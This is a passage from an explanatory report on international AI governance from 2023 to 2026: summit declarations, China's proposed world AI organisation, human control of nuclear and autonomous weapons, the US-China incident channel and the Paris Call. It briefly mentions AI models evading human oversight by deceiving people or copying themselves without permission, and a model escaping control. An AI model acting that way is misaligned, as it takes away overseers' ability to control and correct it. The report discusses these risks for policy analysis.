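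At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU used more exact language. They named a model's ability to "evade human oversight" as a possible source of severe risk, for instance if it deceived people or copied itself without permission. They also planned to develop proposals on risk thresholds before the next summit. The United States, Japan and Britain signed the statement, but China, which took part in the ministers' session, did not.

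The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, ended without agreed thresholds. Fifty-eight countries signed its statement, including China but not the United States or Britain, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). The statement, published by Canada's Prime Minister's Office (2025) as *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, calls for AI that is "human-centric" and safe. Its six main priorities include access to AI, jobs and sustainability, but not catastrophic risk. A country's refusal to sign can mean that it finds a text too weak or too strong. Britain complained that the statement said too little about national security, while the American vice-president warned against excessive regulation.

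In Delhi in February 2026, more than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a voluntary declaration mainly about spreading the benefits of AI. In a video message published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) as *ＡＩインパクト・サミット*, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi called for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and singled out information security among the risks.

| Summit | Position of the main governments | Human control | Catastrophic risk |
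|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | The US, China, Japan and Britain signed | Oversight is one of many issues | Explicit warning |
| Seoul, 2024 (ministers) | The US, Japan and Britain signed, China did not | Models that evade oversight | Thresholds for severe risk to follow |
| Paris, 2025 | China and Japan signed, the US and Britain did not | "Human-centric" AI | Not a priority |
| Delhi, 2026 | The US and China signed | General language on trustworthy AI | Not a main theme |

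More countries signed the later texts, which committed them to less. A petition on Change.org, *AI Summits Need to Take Safety Seriously Again*, quotes the MIT physicist Max Tegmark on the Paris summit: "it almost felt like they were trying to undo Bletchley". His remark is harsh on the organisers, who had set out to cover more subjects, but the leaders' agenda no longer included the proposals on thresholds.

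### China's initiative and its world organisation

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before Bletchley. It combines the call for lasting human control with demands that countries respect each other's sovereignty and not use AI to interfere in one another's affairs or build technological monopolies. The initiative also supports risk-based testing, a larger role for developing countries, and United Nations discussions about an international AI institution.

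Several of these demands would restrict the United States more than China, since American companies and export controls are the obvious targets. The passage on human control does not name any system that a country would have to give up, so it requires no concession from China.

The World AI Cooperation Organization is a more substantial commitment. China proposed it in July 2025, and Xi promoted it at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in South Korea that autumn. He said it could set governance rules and make AI a "public good for the international community", according to Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. Chinese officials suggested Shanghai as its headquarters. In November 2026 China's legislators ratified the agreement to establish it.

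China has gone further than a speech by proposing an organisation, which needs money, staff and members. But China would also gain influence as host, and the plan fits its commercial interests. At a BRICS summit in New Delhi, Xi proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform, which would give developing countries an alternative to expensive Western systems, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Chinese open models would be the natural choice for that platform. The organisation is good evidence that Beijing wants to help write international rules, but the proposal doesn't show whether Beijing would accept a rule that restrains a Chinese laboratory.

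### Nuclear weapons

Human control has its most exact meaning in military policy. In November 2024, the White House said Xi and President Biden had "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that the official Chinese summary made the same point.

This statement is far more specific than "AI under human control", because it concerns a single decision. Agreeing to it also required little of either government, since neither had shown any wish to hand that decision to a machine. And it doesn't cover the systems that inform the decision. If an AI warning system reports an attack and a president has eight minutes to respond, he still makes the choice himself, as the statement requires. But the AI's report may shape his judgment, much as a machine's ranking may influence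 a recruiter who sees it before she opens the file.

Inspectors also cannot verify the promise. Asia Financial noted at the time that it was unclear whether further talks would follow, and official nuclear talks between the two countries had already stalled.

### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon, once switched on, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Governments have discussed such weapons at the United Nations in Geneva for more than a decade, and much of the argument is about definitions.

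China has said since 2018 that it favours a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, which sounds strict. But in a paper for the Geneva talks that year, it described such weapons by five features:

- The weapon is lethal.
- No human intervenes or controls it at any point in its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills regardless of conditions, situations and targets.
- It learns by itself and can exceed what people expected of it.

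If a weapon must have all five characteristics to be banned, a drone that finds and kills people on its own falls outside the ban as long as a commander can recall it. In a 2022 paper, China also described a class of "acceptable" autonomous weapons, which people can suspend at any time. These weapons need only a switch in Baum and Laux's sense, and nobody has to act as a gate. Few armies would want the weapon China proposes to ban, because their own officers couldn't stop it. China's 2018 position also covered only the use of these weapons, not their development.

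The United States has a different gap between words and actions. A Pentagon directive requires weapons to allow commanders "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Commanders can meet this requirement by deciding where and when to deploy a weapon, without approving each target. The United States has preferred voluntary principles to a treaty, and in 2023 it launched a political declaration that more than 50 countries have joined, including Japan and many European states but not China. It voted for UN General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024, then against one in 2025. In September 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (previously titled Defense Secretary), announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand military AI and drones. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, mentions this announcement and two Senate bills on human responsibility in warfare that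 have not passed.

Japan says it will not develop fully autonomous lethal weapons, meaning weapons that operate without human involvement. This rules out more than China's definition does, because a recall button alone would not make such a weapon acceptable. In a joint statement summarised by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *AI分野の協力に関する日仏共同声明* (2026), Japan and France recognise that military AI can improve precision but also raises problems, and they reaffirm the need for human-centred AI technology. They do not specify what a soldier must approve.

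European governments disagree about how to regulate autonomous weapons. France, Germany and several others want to prohibit weapons that operate completely outside human control and regulate the rest. Austria has campaigned for a treaty. Britain says it has no intention of developing fully autonomous weapons but has preferred to rely on existing law. At a summit in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a joint declaration on military AI, but the United States and China did not.

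### Who would slow down?

Governments had a chance to take up a more demanding idea in September 2026, when Sam Altman of OpenAI backed Dario Amodei's call to slow frontier AI development.

Beijing's most dismissive answers came through state media, which treated the appeal for a slowdown as a Cold War tactic. But the foreign ministry's comments on Framework 3.0 showed that it shared the worry behind the appeal. China, which is trying to catch up, objected to the slowdown itself.

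Neither Trump nor Xi was willing to slow AI development for the sake of safety, whatever they said about it. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes Trump as saying that the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes" because other countries "want to stop our progress".

Earlier that month, G20 ministers had agreed in North Carolina that new AI rules should only fill gaps in existing ones, as Jiji Press' *ＡＩ開発規制を抑制* (2026) reported. The declaration that South Korea did not sign followed nineteen days later. Finland and Norway initiated it, and the signatories included Germany, Spain, Canada, Australia, Singapore and the president of the European Commission. They wanted common standards, shared reports of serious incidents and a study of an international institution that could verify compliance and convene governments when a model crosses a capability threshold.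 Creating such an institution would be a real transfer of control.

Most of the countries that build frontier models did not sign the declaration. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India are missing from the list of signatories in *22 nations, incluant plusieurs pays européens, soutiennent l'appel visant à maintenir l'IA* (2026). ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026) suggests that some of them may have preferred to lead their own initiative. Britain's prime minister said he would rather develop standards through the G20, which Britain chairs in 2027. France hosted its own meeting seven weeks later.

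On 23 September, Amodei made narrower proposals to the UN Security Council, starting with a ban on using AI to design biological weapons. He also proposed ways for states to verify each other's commitments, and common tests for loss of control. Governments would give up little by agreeing to the ban, since most have already renounced biological weapons, but accepting verification would be a larger concession.

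### The September summit

Xi visited Washington that week. The United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents. The White House promised that the next exchange would take place by November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said that both leaders would use the new term. China's statement instead called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). Reuters reported that Beijing said only that it valued Washington's use of the new term.

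Trump uses "superintelligence" for AI in general because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. Researchers use the word for AI that far surpasses human abilities. An agreement on "SI incidents" would cover almost any AI failure in Trump's sense, but in the researchers' sense it would exclude a faulty trading agent or a model that breaks into a hospital's server. Operators on both ends of the channel need to know which meaning applies.

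The channel also has no starting date, and neither side has specified which incidents justify a call or what information it must share, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom (2026). Trump did not help when he told reporters that the United States was at least a year ahead and that he was "not looking to open it up". A warning that a model has escaped can be useful without revealing how it was built, but officials will need permission to share some information.

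### Japan at the Paris meeting

On 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting on AI security in France for governments and AI companies. Takaichi took part online. Japanese reports confirm that she urged closer cooperation and that Japan did not sign the closing document.

Jiji Press' *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* reported Takaichi's warning about cyberattacks and "loss of control" but did not mention the declaration. ASCII.jp's *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及* (2026) reproduced her account of the speech and added that the government had declined to join. The next day, Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara explained that Japan should not prejudge any specific approach at this stage, as the Egyptian news site El Balad (2026) reported. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* names Japan as an endorser,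 but this is almost certainly a mistake because the list from the Canadian prime minister's office does not include Japan.

The countries on that list are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed, including Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Tokyo-based Sakana AI, according to NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı* (2026). Google and Meta did not sign, although both had signed the White House accord six weeks earlier. The United States and Britain did not sign either, though the US treasury secretary attended and the British prime minister took part remotely.

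The document, the Paris Call, is voluntary but fairly concrete. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the fullest account of the commitments:

- Governments, developers and researchers will create a common framework for testing models, with attention to weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.
- They will publish results that are not sensitive in a shared public repository.
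- They will strengthen early warnings and reports of serious incidents.
- Developers will give qualified independent experts access to their models and build in ways to interrupt them.
- Governments will clarify who is liable for large-scale damage and open confidential channels for whistleblowers.

Takaichi's speech overlapped with much of this. She offered cooperation on risk assessment and information sharing, and said that Japan was reviewing its AI Act and related rules. She also said that approaches could vary, including in how governments supervise AI. That reservation fits Japan's domestic policy, which lets companies decide how much control is necessary. It suggests that the Japanese government objected more to being tied to a method than to the goal.

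The explanation may also be practical. Kihara said that Paris had sent notice of the meeting only late the previous week, according to Jiji Press' *高市首相、ＡＩ対応で国際連携呼び掛け* (2026). That is little time for a ministry to clear a text, particularly one about liability. Takaichi had also been criticized for missing a G7 video call in October, which gave her a reason to attend even without a decision on the document.

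Japan does sign stricter texts when it has helped negotiate them. In February 2025 it signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, the first legally binding treaty in the field, as Jiji Press' Arabic service (2025) reported. A signature does not bind a country until it ratifies the treaty, but signing is a stronger commitment than Japan has made on frontier models, where it still relies on the Hiroshima Process.

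Japan's government has changed its vocabulary on AI faster than its commitments. Its statement to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, *ＡＩガバナンスに関するグローバル・ダイアログ* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs), listed the risks of AI as false information, privacy, intellectual property and cybersecurity. Takaichi went beyond that list when she used "loss of control" to describe a security problem of frontier AI. Japan's Guidelines use the phrase for factory robots. She also promised to host an AI summit soon. In December 2025 the government had been aiming for 2028, according to The Japan News' *Japan Aims to Host AI Summit in 2028 to Ensure Safety* (2025).

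### Shenzhen and the "joint guardrails"

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the APEC summit. Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to prevent security risks and ensure that AI "always" remains under human control, according to Xinhua's account in Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. Trump told the APEC leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" (Hürriyet Daily News, *US opposes globalist regulation of AI*, 2026).

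The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific. He said in a television interview that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep people always "involved in any military decisions" made by AI, and not to let it be autonomous "for major military actions". Trump then spoke of "joint guardrails", according to Frudd, and told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". Despite his opposition to regulation, Trump is evidently open to some arrangement with Xi, although he ruled out anything that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value".

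Bessent's two phrases describe different rules. Some ships' guns shoot down incoming missiles automatically. The first phrase would require a person to be involved each time such a gun fires, because firing is a military decision. The second would probably let the gun fire on its own, because one interception is hardly a major action. "Involved" is also vague, since it could describe an officer who approves the target or one who switched the system on that morning. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

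The public records of the two meetings overlap only in part:

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue (September) | Super Intelligence Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Incident channel (September) | Agreed, no starting date | Agreed, few details |
| Human control (November) | Humans involved in military decisions | AI in general remains under human control |
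| What follows (November) | "Joint guardrails" | More communication and coordination |

The third row matters most. The Xinhua text quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) does not mention military decisions. Xi may still have agreed to what Bessent described, since official summaries leave out much. But the 2024 promise on nuclear weapons appeared in a White House statement, and Beijing's own summary echoed it. The broader 2026 promise rests on an American minister's interview, so outsiders should treat it as an American account of a conversation until China confirms it.

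On 16 November, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Bessent said that the understanding on military AI would not affect the AI race. He called Chinese models "dangerous" and said an American lead was the best defence against them. Because American companies lose sales under the chip rules, those rules are stronger evidence of Washington's priorities than the guardrails are.

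### Which promises can outsiders check?

| Commitment | What outsiders can check | What they can't |
|---|---|---|
| Company frameworks (Seoul, 2024) | Whether a company has published one | Whether it follows the framework internally |
| Human control of nuclear use (2024) | Whether both governments repeat it | How their command systems work |
| US-China incident channel (September 2026) | Whether it opens, if the governments announce it | Whether either side reports everything |
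| Paris Call (November 2026) | Whether test results appear in the repository | Whether a shutdown works, unless independent testers try it |
| Humans in military decisions (November 2026) | Whether the governments publish a definition | Whether a person approved an operation |

Outsiders can check a document, a date or a public database, and they have already caught companies that failed to keep the promise they made in Seoul. But they can't see whether a person makes the decision inside a military command. Inspecting a drone might also reveal little, because a software change can let the same drone attack without the approval it needed on its previous mission.

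The Paris Call is easier to verify than anything Washington and Beijing have agreed with each other, but the governments that signed it host few of the leading developers. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) also points out that the French communiqué sets no timetable or sanctions. Anthropic and OpenAI did sign, so the first test will be whether independent experts get access to their next models and the results appear in the repository.

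Washington and Beijing could take a small first step by publishing what counts as an incident and how soon each must tell the other about one. This would not slow either country's laboratories or reveal a model's design. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.
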